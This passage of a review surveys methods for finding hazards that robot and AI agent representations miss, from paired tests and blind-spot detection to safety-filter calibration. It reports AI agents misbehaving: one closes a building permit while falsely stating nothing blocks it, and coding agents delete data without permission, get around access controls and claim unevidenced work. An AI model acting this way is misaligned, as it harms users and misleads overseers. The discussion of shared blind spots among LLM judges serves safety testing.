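Without matched pairs, a response to danger is hard to tell from a response to something else. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three robot policies about 1,500 videos of household accidents. The policies' visual features changed more than usual when the harm became visible, but accidents also involve sudden movement. Controlling for movement and changes in appearance reduced the effect to about a third of its original size. The policies' first actions mostly moved the gripper towards the danger, but Vo and Phung did not compare these with actions in calm scenes, so they could not tell whether the danger had influenced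 the actions.

In a paired test, a robot that is too clumsy to carry out the dangerous action will seem safe. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, therefore matched each unsafe task with a safe one that required the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of a stove. They also recorded whether the robot approached the object and whether it reached a point where the harm was almost unavoidable, so that dropping the power bank did not count as caution. Fine-tuning on safe tasks alone made four policies better at those tasks and also more likely to complete the dangerous ones. The instruction's wording changed along with the object, so the pairs differ in slightly more than the hazard.

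An agent could also pass a paired test by stopping whenever the hazard is present. *EMBGuard* (2026), which trains guards for household robots, adds a third scene in which the hazard remains but the action avoids it. In its example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous, but moving the power strip is not. For the hospital robot, the third scene would be a wet corridor with nobody in it, where the robot doesn't need to brake to avoid a collision.

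World models can take the same kind of test. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, wrote 72 pairs of scenes for systems that generate video, which developers increasingly use to simulate the results of a robot's actions. The scenes in a pair differed in one condition, such as whether food going into hot oil was frozen or had been thawed and dried. The researchers generated eight videos of each scene and kept the best. For Google's Veo 3.1, 68 pairs were usable:

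| Where the expected accident appeared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Risky scene only | 15 |
| Safe scene only | 1 |
| Both scenes | 1 |
| Neither scene | 51 |

The model's response did depend on the condition. If the condition had made no difference, each of the 16 pairs with an accident in just one scene would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would have occurred about 0.05% of the time. But the model still missed the accident in 52 of 68 risky scenes, so a planner that relied on these videos would usually have had no warning.

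OpenAI's Sora 2 showed a similar but smaller difference. The other four systems never produced the expected accident in either scene, so the pairs could not show whether the condition affected them. When Lai and colleagues described the accident in the instruction, all four depicted it in at least 84% of cases. The systems could draw a fire, but they did not produce one from the frozen food and hot oil alone.

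### Where do the examples come from?

All of these tests need labelled examples of the hazard. Developers can stage some hazards safely, for example by wetting a floor or using a dummy in place of a person. Others are too dangerous or expensive to stage, but developers can sometimes label them with a sensor that the finished robot will not have. Kim and colleagues, for example, used thermal images to label overheated wax, including for the filter that had only a colour camera. The label should also record the property that matters, so if the concern is friction, a measured stopping distance is better than a note that the floor was wet.

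Simulators make it easy to create pairs of scenes that differ only in a hazard. *CAPSafe* (2026) copies a simulated home and changes only the properties that make an action dangerous, such as whether a stove burner is hot. This produced 732,370 combinations of an action and an environment. For driving, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) painted one hazard into the camera image of each of 66 real scenes. It then scored separately whether the model mentioned the hazard in its reasoning and whether its planned path changed, so that a correct description of the hazard wasn't counted as a safe action.

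Artificial examples are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real hazard. If a simulator draws water as a bright blue patch, an encoder may respond to the patch but still miss a thin film of water on a grey floor.

### Do explanations reveal what the tester does not suspect?

Explanation methods seem to let testers avoid naming the hazard first. They show what a finished model's answers depend on. Some produce a heat map of the most influential parts of an image, some rank the training examples that most affected an answer, and some measure how much the answer depends on a concept such as "stripes", using examples the tester supplies.

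In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds on models with a known fault. In one case, the model estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray. The researchers had stamped a hospital tag on every training image from one age group, and the model learned to rely on the tag. In other cases they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

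When the tester knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, heat maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so even for models that ignored it. The methods did poorly at detecting the blur even when the tester knew to look for it. To represent a tester who suspects nothing, the researchers compared explanations from faulty and normal models on images without the tag, and no method reliably revealed the fault.

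They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 3 | 2 |

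The explanations made participants somewhat more doubtful, but they rejected the model only when they had both the warning and the concept method. That method requires the tester to name the concept.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three artificial flaws, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time for models it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from other models with the same flaw, so somebody had to know the flaw to create the training data.

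Later methods automate more of the search. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, linked a model's predictions to particular regions of its training images. They found small patches that the model used as shortcuts and that ordinary heat maps had missed. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extracted the sounds that explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe them, and used a language model to find recurring themes. They found, for example, that a classifier relied on laughter to detect applause. A person still has to judge which themes are spurious.

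*UNMASK* (2026) adds a check on whether a text classifier relies on a suspected feature. The check uses training examples where the feature is present but the answer that usually goes with it is wrong, and tests whether the classifier gives that answer unusually often. It therefore requires training data that contains such exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that an automatic method for grouping images by the model's apparent reasons worked poorly when exceptions were very rare or the features were complex.

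These newer results weaken the claim that explanations cannot reveal an unsuspected feature, but they concern features that occur in the data and that the model uses. In the hospital's dry corridors, a heat map of the robot's braking decision would correctly highlight the person ahead, but it would not show that water was missing from the robot's representation. Explanations could be more useful if some corridors had been wet and the robot had learned to slow down at the yellow signs. A heat map that highlighted the signs would give the developers a reason to remove one and test the robot on the same wet floor.

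## How can hazards nobody named be found?

Developers build probes and paired tests only for hazards that somebody has already named. A developer who removes a yellow sign to test the robot on a wet floor, for example, already suspects that wet floors matter. If a hazard is missing from the agent's features, neither the agent nor an out-of-distribution detector that reads those features can detect the omission from them alone. A search for an unnamed hazard therefore needs another source of information, such as a person who can see more than the agent, a simulator, a second model, written reports of failures, or a signal that something has gone wrong. That source largely determines which hazards the search can find.

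### An observer who sees more

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that move from a simulator to the real world. In its example, a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles, so on a real road the agent represents an ambulance as ordinary traffic and drives on when it should pull over.

Their method relies on an overseer who sees the real situation and can judge the agent's actions. Let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in the real situation s and 1 if it is not, and let π(z) be the agent's learned action in state z of its representation. In this notation, z is a blind spot if

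A(s, π(z)) = 1 for at least one real situation s that the agent represents as z

This definition needs no list of hazards. The overseer has to recognise that the agent should not have driven on, but does not have to work out that the agent lacks a feature for ambulances.

The overseer can give feedback by correcting the agent or by demonstrating the task. With corrections, the agent acts and the overseer stops it whenever it does something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the overseer performs the task while the agent notes each moment when it would have acted differently. Several actions may be acceptable in the same situation, so the overseer can also review these differences afterwards to see which are mistakes.

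A single correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that a state is safe, because the next real situation that looks the same to the agent may be dangerous. Suppose 1% of the corridors that look alike to the hospital robot are wet. An overseer who watches 100 approaches has a 37% chance of seeing only dry floors, and one who watches 300 still has a 5% chance. If the cleaners mop at night and the overseer works during the day, the overseer could label 10,000 approaches safe without ever seeing a wet floor.

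Ramakrishnan and colleagues first combine the labels for each state, using a statistical method that estimates how reliable the labels are. They then train a classifier that uses the agent's own features to predict how likely a state is to be a blind spot, even if the overseer never saw that state. If the probability is high enough, the agent asks for help before it acts.

One test used a version of FlappyBird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In training, the bird learned to fly high and swoop down to each gap. In the test, some pipes were copper, and the bird lost 100 points for flying high near one. The bird's features included the positions of the pipes but not their material. The overseer was a program that had learned the best actions for the real task. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient version also accepted less serious mistakes.

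| How the bird learned when to ask | Reward, strict overseer | States where it asked | Reward, lenient overseer | States where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, every difference counted as a warning | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

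After learning from the lenient overseer's corrections, the bird asked in only 14% of states and closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking. But its reward was still −125, which is far from safe when one dangerous moment subtracts 100 points.

The bird did worse with reviewed demonstrations from the lenient overseer than with no help. The expert flew low near copper pipes, so it never showed the bird the dangerous positions. The review then classed the bird's early departures from the expert's route as acceptable, so the bird did not ask for help and ended up flying high.

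The results in a second game also depended on which states the overseer judged. The agent had to catch falling fruit but could not tell that some of it was bad. The blind-spot classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 when a strict overseer judged randomly chosen states, but only 0.45 to 0.49 with demonstrations or corrections. However, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider labels on random states unrealistic because a person cannot easily jump between random moments of a real task.

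Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that imperfect overseers could help because their demonstrations covered more varied situations. Agents with imperfect policies marked more states as blind spots and became more cautious. The researchers also applied each correction to the states that the agent would probably have reached next, so the agent could learn about a dangerous region without entering it.

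The method assumes that blind spots are related to features the agent already has. For example, an ambulance is larger than most cars, so an agent that represents size can learn to ask about large vehicles. It will also ask about harmless vans, because the classifier uses the agent's features, which don't distinguish vans from ambulances. If the hospital's floors are often wet near the entrance on rainy mornings, a robot that knows its location and the time can learn to ask there. But if spills are equally likely everywhere, it can only ask before every approach to a person or not ask at all.

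The overseer also has to perceive the danger and stop the agent in time. A person who cannot see the film left by the new disinfectant will accept the robot's late braking until it slips. It is also hard to watch a machine closely when it rarely makes mistakes, as the Uber operator's inattention showed.

### Judging behaviour that has not happened

A person can judge dangerous behaviour before it happens if a computer generates examples. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such method, ReQueST. It first trains a generator on recorded behaviour to model where the agent might start and what each action would do. The generator produces short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of networks learns to predict these labels, and the agent plans actions that score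 well on the predictions.

To choose a sequence τ to show the user, the method maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the generator, and λ controls how realistic the sequence has to be. J(τ) measures how useful the user's answer would be. The method uses four versions of J in turn. They favour sequences on which the ensemble's predictions disagree, sequences it scores highly, sequences it scores as dangerous, and sequences unlike any the user has already labelled. The highly scored sequences can expose behaviour that the ensemble wrongly scores as good.

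In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area without entering a trap. During training, it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap in the upper right, and rarely went near it. During testing, it started in the upper right corner. Methods limited to questions about behaviour in the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

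This was an easy case for inventing situations. Each state was a pair of coordinates, so the method could propose any point in the square. A program that knew the trap's location simulated the user. Reddy and colleagues also set λ to zero, because they had designed the task so that realistic sequences would not reach the trap. In a racing game whose states were images, realistic sequences worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find it hard to interpret images unlike those in training. A useful question therefore has to differ enough from the training data to reveal something new, but still make sense to the person answering it.

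The generator also needs training data relevant to whatever it is supposed to invent. In another test, the training environment showed only the handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than methods limited to the training environment, but its generator had learned from images of all ten digits. A generator trained only on the hospital's dry corridors could probably show the robot driving too close to a person, but it would be unlikely to show water.

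A later study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), applied ReQueST to a three-dimensional simulation. ReQueST led to about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as standard reinforcement learning. The remaining incidents can happen while people collect data for the generator, so collecting it safely could bring the total close to zero. The study assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, so its approach would again not cover the invisible film.

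### Searching for failures in a simulator

A simulator can sometimes replace the person, because it can record a fall or collision whatever the cause. Developers could then run the agent at random until it fails, but this is slow when failures are rare. To be reasonably confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, they would have to test it for at least that distance.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, sped up the search for failures by using data from training, when the agent still failed often. They trained a network on the starting conditions and outcomes of those earlier episodes to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. To test the finished agent, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

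They tested the method on a simulated car, where a failure was a collision with a wall, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five trained agents in each case.

| Agent | Random testing | Search guided by predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes, and random testing needed more episodes than that to have a 95% chance of detecting a single fall. Random testing took about 77 hours on average to find one, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler and often faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

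This kind of search can find a dangerous combination of conditions that nobody has thought of. For the hospital robot, this might be a heavy load, a gentle slope and a person who steps out from behind a door. But the search can only combine conditions that the simulator varies. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept their search within the range of conditions used in training. Under that limit, a robot trained only on dry floors would be tested only on dry floors. The developers could make the simulator vary floor friction, but only after someone had thought of it.

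The predictor also relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If an early version of the hospital robot barely moves, it provides no examples of braking too late. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is not enough when the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

### Models that rely on different features

Developers may also find a neglected feature by training a second model that cannot use the features the first model relies on most. If the two models then give different outputs for the same situation, the difference may come from a feature that the first model does not use.

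Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, trained small classifiers on features from a large pretrained image network. On the Waterbirds images, the network supplied 2,048 features, but the classifier's answers depended mainly on three directions in the space of those features. To show this, the researchers combined one image's components along those three directions with the rest of another image's features. The classifier still gave the correct label for the first image 91.5% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy of 91.9%.

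Their method, OrthoP, removes such directions from the features and trains a second classifier on the rest. They measured the share of the more accurate classifier's mistakes that the other avoided. On Waterbirds, this was 2.9% for two classifiers trained in the usual way and 14.5% with OrthoP. On a two-class set of ordinary photographs, it rose from 3.9% to 21.2%. Even with OrthoP, the classifiers shared most of their mistakes. Averaging their outputs also made the predictions more robust to random noise in the features.

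A developer could use the disagreements to search for hazards, although Morwani and colleagues, who wanted more robust classifiers, did not. Suppose the hospital robot trained in corridors where every wet floor had a yellow sign, and its first model relies on the signs. A second model without access to that feature has to recognise wet floors another way, such as by their shine. When the robot later films an unmarked spill, the first model predicts a normal stopping distance and the second predicts a long one. A person who checks the image can see the water without having suspected it beforehand. Checking images would take people's time, and some disagreements would be false leads, such as those caused by a freshly polished floor.

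The second model can learn the neglected feature only if the feature is available to it and helps predict the right answer in training. OrthoP starts from features that another network has extracted, so it cannot restore anything that network dropped. If every training corridor was dry, learning to detect shine would not have helped either model. Disagreement between the models is therefore most useful for finding hazard variables that are encoded but unused. It may also reveal some unencoded ones if the second model has its own encoder and the training data includes the hazard.

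### Generating risks and scenarios automatically

For language-model agents that work with software, much of the relevant information is already in text. Developers can have another language model read about known failures, or turn a general description of a risk into many detailed tests.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that starts from broad search terms and uses a language model to extract risks from research papers. It adds a risk category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. It also merges categories that differ only in wording, deletes those that have lost their support, and uses gaps in the list to choose its next searches. The resulting test set has 1,600 cases in 124 risk categories. The threshold filters out idiosyncratic or mistaken ideas, but it also excludes new hazards until several sources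 have described them. The researchers suggest that the same process could read databases of software vulnerabilities, which might shorten the delay.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, focused on generating scenarios. They defined 16 types of risk, and experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each. GPT-5.4 then wrote 100 more candidates per type. After automated scoring and filtering, with people checking a sample, 60 per type remained, for a total of 1,072 scenarios including those the experts wrote.

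In one scenario, an agent helps a city office close building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show that it still needs a second fire inspection. A simulated user keeps pressing the agent to finish. In the published example, the agent opens the records and finds the pending inspection, but then writes that nothing prevents closing the permit and closes it.

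The researchers ran 12 agents through all the scenarios twice, once with instructions that stressed trust and once with a safety warning. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. Unsafe behaviour was most common when the risk was misleading information, at 77.9% of runs.

Writing over a thousand interactive scenarios by hand would take far longer than generating them, and an engineer might never have thought of testing a permit office. But the generator worked from types of risk that people had already defined, so it could find new settings for a known problem more easily than it could find a new problem. Jia and colleagues say that their scenarios cannot cover every failure in real use and that their simulations leave out much of the ambiguity and unreliability of real systems.

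### Learning from a bare danger signal

An agent can also learn from a signal that something was dangerous, even without an explanation. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with language models in small grid worlds and in text-based tasks such as moving a database. After each action, the agent received one bit, either a warning or no warning. After several attempts, it reviewed them and wrote itself a list of rules for the next round. The model's weights did not change.

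In one grid, a box blocked the shortest route to the goal. Pushing it down trapped it in a corner for good, while pushing it sideways took slightly longer but did no lasting damage. The shorter route earned 45 visible points and the longer one 43, but a hidden score penalised the damage. The agent was never told about the penalty, but it worked out from the warnings that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe.

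Across the experiments, agents typically found safe behaviour within 5 to 15 attempts, but agents that reviewed only their visible scores often got worse. In a boat-racing grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with the best possible hidden score of 20 but fell to −10 after two rounds of reflecting on reward alone.

The rules were new to the agents, but in the box example the grid already showed the relevant variables, the box's position and the agent's direction. The agent only had to learn that they mattered. A missing variable is harder to find this way. If the hospital robot cannot represent wetness, it will sometimes receive a warning and sometimes not, in situations it cannot tell apart.

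The agent may then dismiss the warning as noise. Gallego also tested false alarms, and even when half of all harmless steps produced one, safety scores fell by only 15% on average, though by 59% in the worst case. In some runs the agents filtered out false alarms by treating an action as dangerous only if it had triggered warnings in at least two attempts. Suppose the floor is wet on one approach in ten, and the robot makes three approaches per round and gets a genuine warning each time the floor is wet. It will receive at least one warning in 27% of rounds, but two or more in only about 3%. The agents' rule would therefore discard most of the evidence of a wet floor.

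The blind-spot method, by contrast, treats a single correction as proof of danger. That is sensible if the overseer is reliable, but if the overseer raises many false alarms, the agent would soon ask for help everywhere. Someone probably has to look at the situation that prompted the correction to tell whether it was a false alarm or the agent's representation is missing a variable.

Gallego suspects that missed warnings would do more harm than false ones, but did not test them. The rules also cover only failures that the agent has experienced, so it has to do something dangerous before it can learn. This does little harm in a grid world or with a test dummy, but it would be unacceptable with patients in a hospital corridor. The method also needs something to detect the danger, and in these experiments the warnings came from the hidden score, which had the hazards built in.

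### When the search has the same gap

A language model that searches for hazards may lack the same variable as the agent it is testing, and this is more likely the more similar their training was. GPT-5 could propose household accidents that robots had not encountered because it had read about far more than the robots' demonstrations contained. But when one language model tests another, both have probably learned from much the same text and may have similar gaps.

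In Jia and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, built the simulated tools, played the user and acted as the main judge. If it did not recognise an action as harmful, it would probably not write a scenario about it, and might judge the action safe if it appeared anyway. Three other models also judged the runs, and most pairs of judges agreed in more than 85% of cases. They could agree because they judged well or because they missed the same harms. If four judges each miss 20% of some kind of harm, all four miss the same case only 0.16% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but adding judges makes no difference when they all miss the same 20%.

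People also checked some of the judgements, which is better evidence because they may notice things the model does not. But they could only assess scenarios the model had written, so their checks could not reveal the ones it had left out.

Tests that inspect results instead of relying on a model's judgment reduce the problem but do not remove it. VERA uses short programs to check whether an agent has, for example, changed a file or sent a message. A language model also writes those programs, so they test only for harm the model has already described.

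Real accidents give some idea of how much a literature search could miss. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. They compared these with the risks discussed in 185 research papers from 2020 to 2025. The table shows some of the largest differences.

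| Failure | Reported incidents | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting code or data without permission | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or work | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Exposing passwords or other secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages that do not exist | 1 | 6 |

A system that read only these papers would have learned more about invented packages than about deleted code. VERA's searches might do better, because they are not limited to these papers and VERA's examples of risk include unauthorised changes. The comparison is therefore evidence that the research literature can lag behind experience, but it does not measure what VERA missed.

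Incident reports also have gaps, because someone has to notice the damage, trace it to the agent and report it. Al Hasan and Biswas used three language models to narrow 16,586 reports to 789 before people read them, so the models could have filtered out an unfamiliar kind of failure.

One of the incidents shows that such reports can reveal hazards the papers missed, but that the harm may come first. A developer asked an AI agent to set up cloud services for a small test dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and gave no warning. The developer discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. Only two of the 547 incidents involved this kind of waste, and none of the papers discussed it.

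## What can be done about a gap?

When a test shows that an agent lacks a hazard variable, the right repair depends on where the variable is lost. Most repairs have a drawback, usually that the agent refuses some safe actions, and several studies measured it.

### Adding a sensor or limiting where the agent works

If no sensor responds to the hazard variable, developers can add one that does, like the infrared camera for the wax or the touch sensor for the rice. The new sensor also has to respond early enough. A moisture sensor under the hospital robot detects water only once the robot has reached it, which is too late if the puddle starts 1 m from a person. The robot could get this information sooner from the cleaning schedule. Either way, the developers need to include wet floors in the training data, or the encoder may discard the new signal as it discarded the shine.

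Some variables are hard to sense. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a paper on predicting from camera images whether a robot will stay safe, gives the example of an aircraft whose safety depends on stresses inside its parts. The alternative for such hazards is to limit where or how the machine operates. MiR does this by requiring a dry floor, but that limit protects people only if someone notices when the floor is wet.

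A speed limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing. A vehicle that slows at a rate a and has to stop within a distance d can travel at most at

v = √(2ad)

For a person 1 m away and the wet-floor braking rate of 0.6 m/s², the speed limit is 1.10 m/s, and the robot takes 37% longer to cover the same stretch than it does at 1.5 m/s. If the designers assume braking half as strong, to allow for a slippery film that nobody has identified, the limit falls to 0.77 m/s and the robot takes 94% longer.

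Robotaxis have faced cruder limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). In the same month, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These limits work regardless of what the software represents, but they also prevent trips that would have been safe.

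### Training with a sensor that the robot will not carry

When the camera records some trace of the hazard variable but the encoder drops it, an extra sensor can help even if the robot has it only during training. In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, the world model received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour image and the matching infrared image during training. This rewarded it for learning whatever the colour images and the robot's actions revealed about temperature. After training, the robot used only the colour camera.

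The table shows the results of 20 trials for each version. The brightness values are for the wax in the infrared image, and anything above 0.75 counts as overheated.

| Cameras in training | Cameras in use | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

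After the extra training, the new encoder's features contained slightly less normalised information about overheating, as measured by a probe, than those of the colour-only model (0.15 compared with 0.22). The model's predictions still improved, with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the colour-only model and 0.99 for the model with both cameras. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, although it still could not estimate how close the wax was to the limit. The filter therefore chose the right action but often took the pan off the heat much earlier than necessary. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the gain came from better features or from better predictions.

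The hospital robot's developers could do something similar by fitting a friction-measuring wheel to the robots that record the training data, in both wet and dry corridors. The encoder would learn to predict the wheel's reading from the camera image, so the delivery robots would need only the camera. This can work only when the water leaves a visible trace in the image.

### Giving the safety filter its own encoder

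Safety labels can also be used to train the encoder. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use them in the maze with the movable block. The first trains a classifier on the features of an already trained world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's training, so that the planner and the filter share a representation. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only the labels.

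They set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards. They measured refusals on recorded actions, then ran the same planner with each filter.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with the block | Runs ending in contact with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 11% | 37% |
| Classifier on the world model's features | 30% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 32% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
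| Separate encoder | 16% | 72% | 1% | 6% |

The planner reached as many goals with the separate encoder as it did without a filter, and it had far fewer collisions. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, but they often stopped the ball before it could reach the goal. Adding labels to the world model's training changed little, perhaps because they were only one part of its training objective. The resulting filter distinguished the two scenes of a pair in only 10% of cases, far less often than the separate encoder did.

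The choice of encoder matters most when the safety requirement is strict. When the filters were allowed to accept only 0.2% of hazards, the filter using the world model's features refused 67% of safe actions, and the one with a separate encoder refused 28%. When they were allowed to accept 20% of hazards, both refused about 4% of safe actions.

These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The training labels also included collisions with the block, so the separate encoder was trained on examples of the hazard it needed to represent. If the safety labels came only from dry corridors, training would not push an encoder to represent water.

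### Connecting a variable to the decision

If the features already contain the hazard variable, developers can keep the encoder and change how the agent uses that variable. For a language agent, they can simply add an explicit prohibition, which affected Mythos 5 much more than facts about the danger did. For a robot, *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that accepts a new constraint as a picture while the robot is in use.

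In an experiment, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. A user showed the filter an image of the chocolates in a part of the table where they should not go, and the filter kept them out of that area. The user could change the forbidden area by showing the filter a different image.

The filter encodes the user's image as c and compares it with the current state z. A small network called the projector, P, first converts both into features that reflect how alike two situations are in terms of safety:

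similarity = cosine of the angle between P(z) and P(c)

The filter treats a state as a failure if its similarity to a constraint image reaches a set threshold. In training, it uses random images from the world model's data as constraints and learns which states lead unavoidably to a situation like the one shown. It therefore needs no retraining when a user supplies a new image.

In a simulated driving task, the filter had a balanced accuracy of 94.2% across 50 constraints, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. Without the projector, balanced accuracy fell to 75.5%, because similarity in the world model's own features was a poor guide to danger. On the real table, the filter recognised a forbidden area between two areas that had specialised filters, and neither specialised filter detected it.

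Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only with images like those in the world model's training data and that the projector needs detailed labels. For the chocolates, those labels described the objects' positions, so "similar" meant "in a similar place". If a hospital manager gave such a filter a photograph of a wet corridor, the robot might avoid that corridor even when it was dry and still drive too fast on other wet floors.

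### Choosing the threshold

A filter usually gives each proposed action a danger score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the filter to refuse the action. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from recorded hazards. In the version that Mootz and colleagues used, it has four steps:

1. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a hazard.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in training, and record the filter's score for each.
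3. Calculate k = δ(n + 1) and round it down to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at least that much.

Suppose the hospital robot's developers have nine recorded hazards with these scores:

0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.70, 0.77, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97

With δ = 20%, k is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.48. If the next hazard comes from the same source as these nine, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. The filter accepts it only if it ranks in the lowest two, which has a probability of 2/10, or 20%.

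The limit on missed hazards holds even if the filter is inaccurate, but an inaccurate filter typically refuses more safe actions than an accurate one. For a limit of 2%, the developers need at least 49 example hazards, because with fewer, k rounds down to zero.

The 20% is also an average over the sets of hazards that the developers might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give much weaker protection. With nine independent hazards and this rule, the filter's true miss rate has about a one in five chance of being above 30%.

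Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration for the opaque bottle of rice. They recorded 50 spills and chose a limit of 12%, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest spill probability the world model had predicted. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had often predicted that a spill was unlikely. They then ran each calibrated filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

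| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: harmless pour refused |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

After calibration, the camera-only robot was as safe as the one with a touch sensor, but only because it treated most bottles as if they were full. The robot with the touch sensor refused half as many harmless pours.

### Hazards missing from the calibration set

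The guarantee holds only if future hazards resemble the ones used for calibration. Suppose all nine of the hospital robot's recorded hazards involved heavy loads on dry floors, and the robot approaches a person on a wet floor with a light load. The robot's features are the same as on a dry floor, where braking late with a light load is safe. The filter therefore gives late braking a score of 0.10 and accepts it every time, and the 20% limit does not cover these cases.

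A filter can also meet an overall limit while doing poorly on one kind of hazard, even when the calibration set includes that kind. In the maze, one filter met its overall target but did much worse on hazards that the block caused. A filter could even miss every hazard of one type and still meet a 2% limit, if that type made up no more than 2% of hazards and the filter caught all the others.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured how far results can fall short of such a guarantee when the data changes. The study calibrated five models that predict chronic kidney disease, so that each model's set of possible diagnoses should include the right one 90% of the time. On test patients from the original dataset, four of the five met the target. On patients from a different dataset, all five models' sets included the right diagnosis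 between 21% and 25% of the time.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of situation can help with rare hazards. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses them for robots because a single threshold can leave underrepresented situations badly protected. But each kind of situation then needs its own calibration examples.

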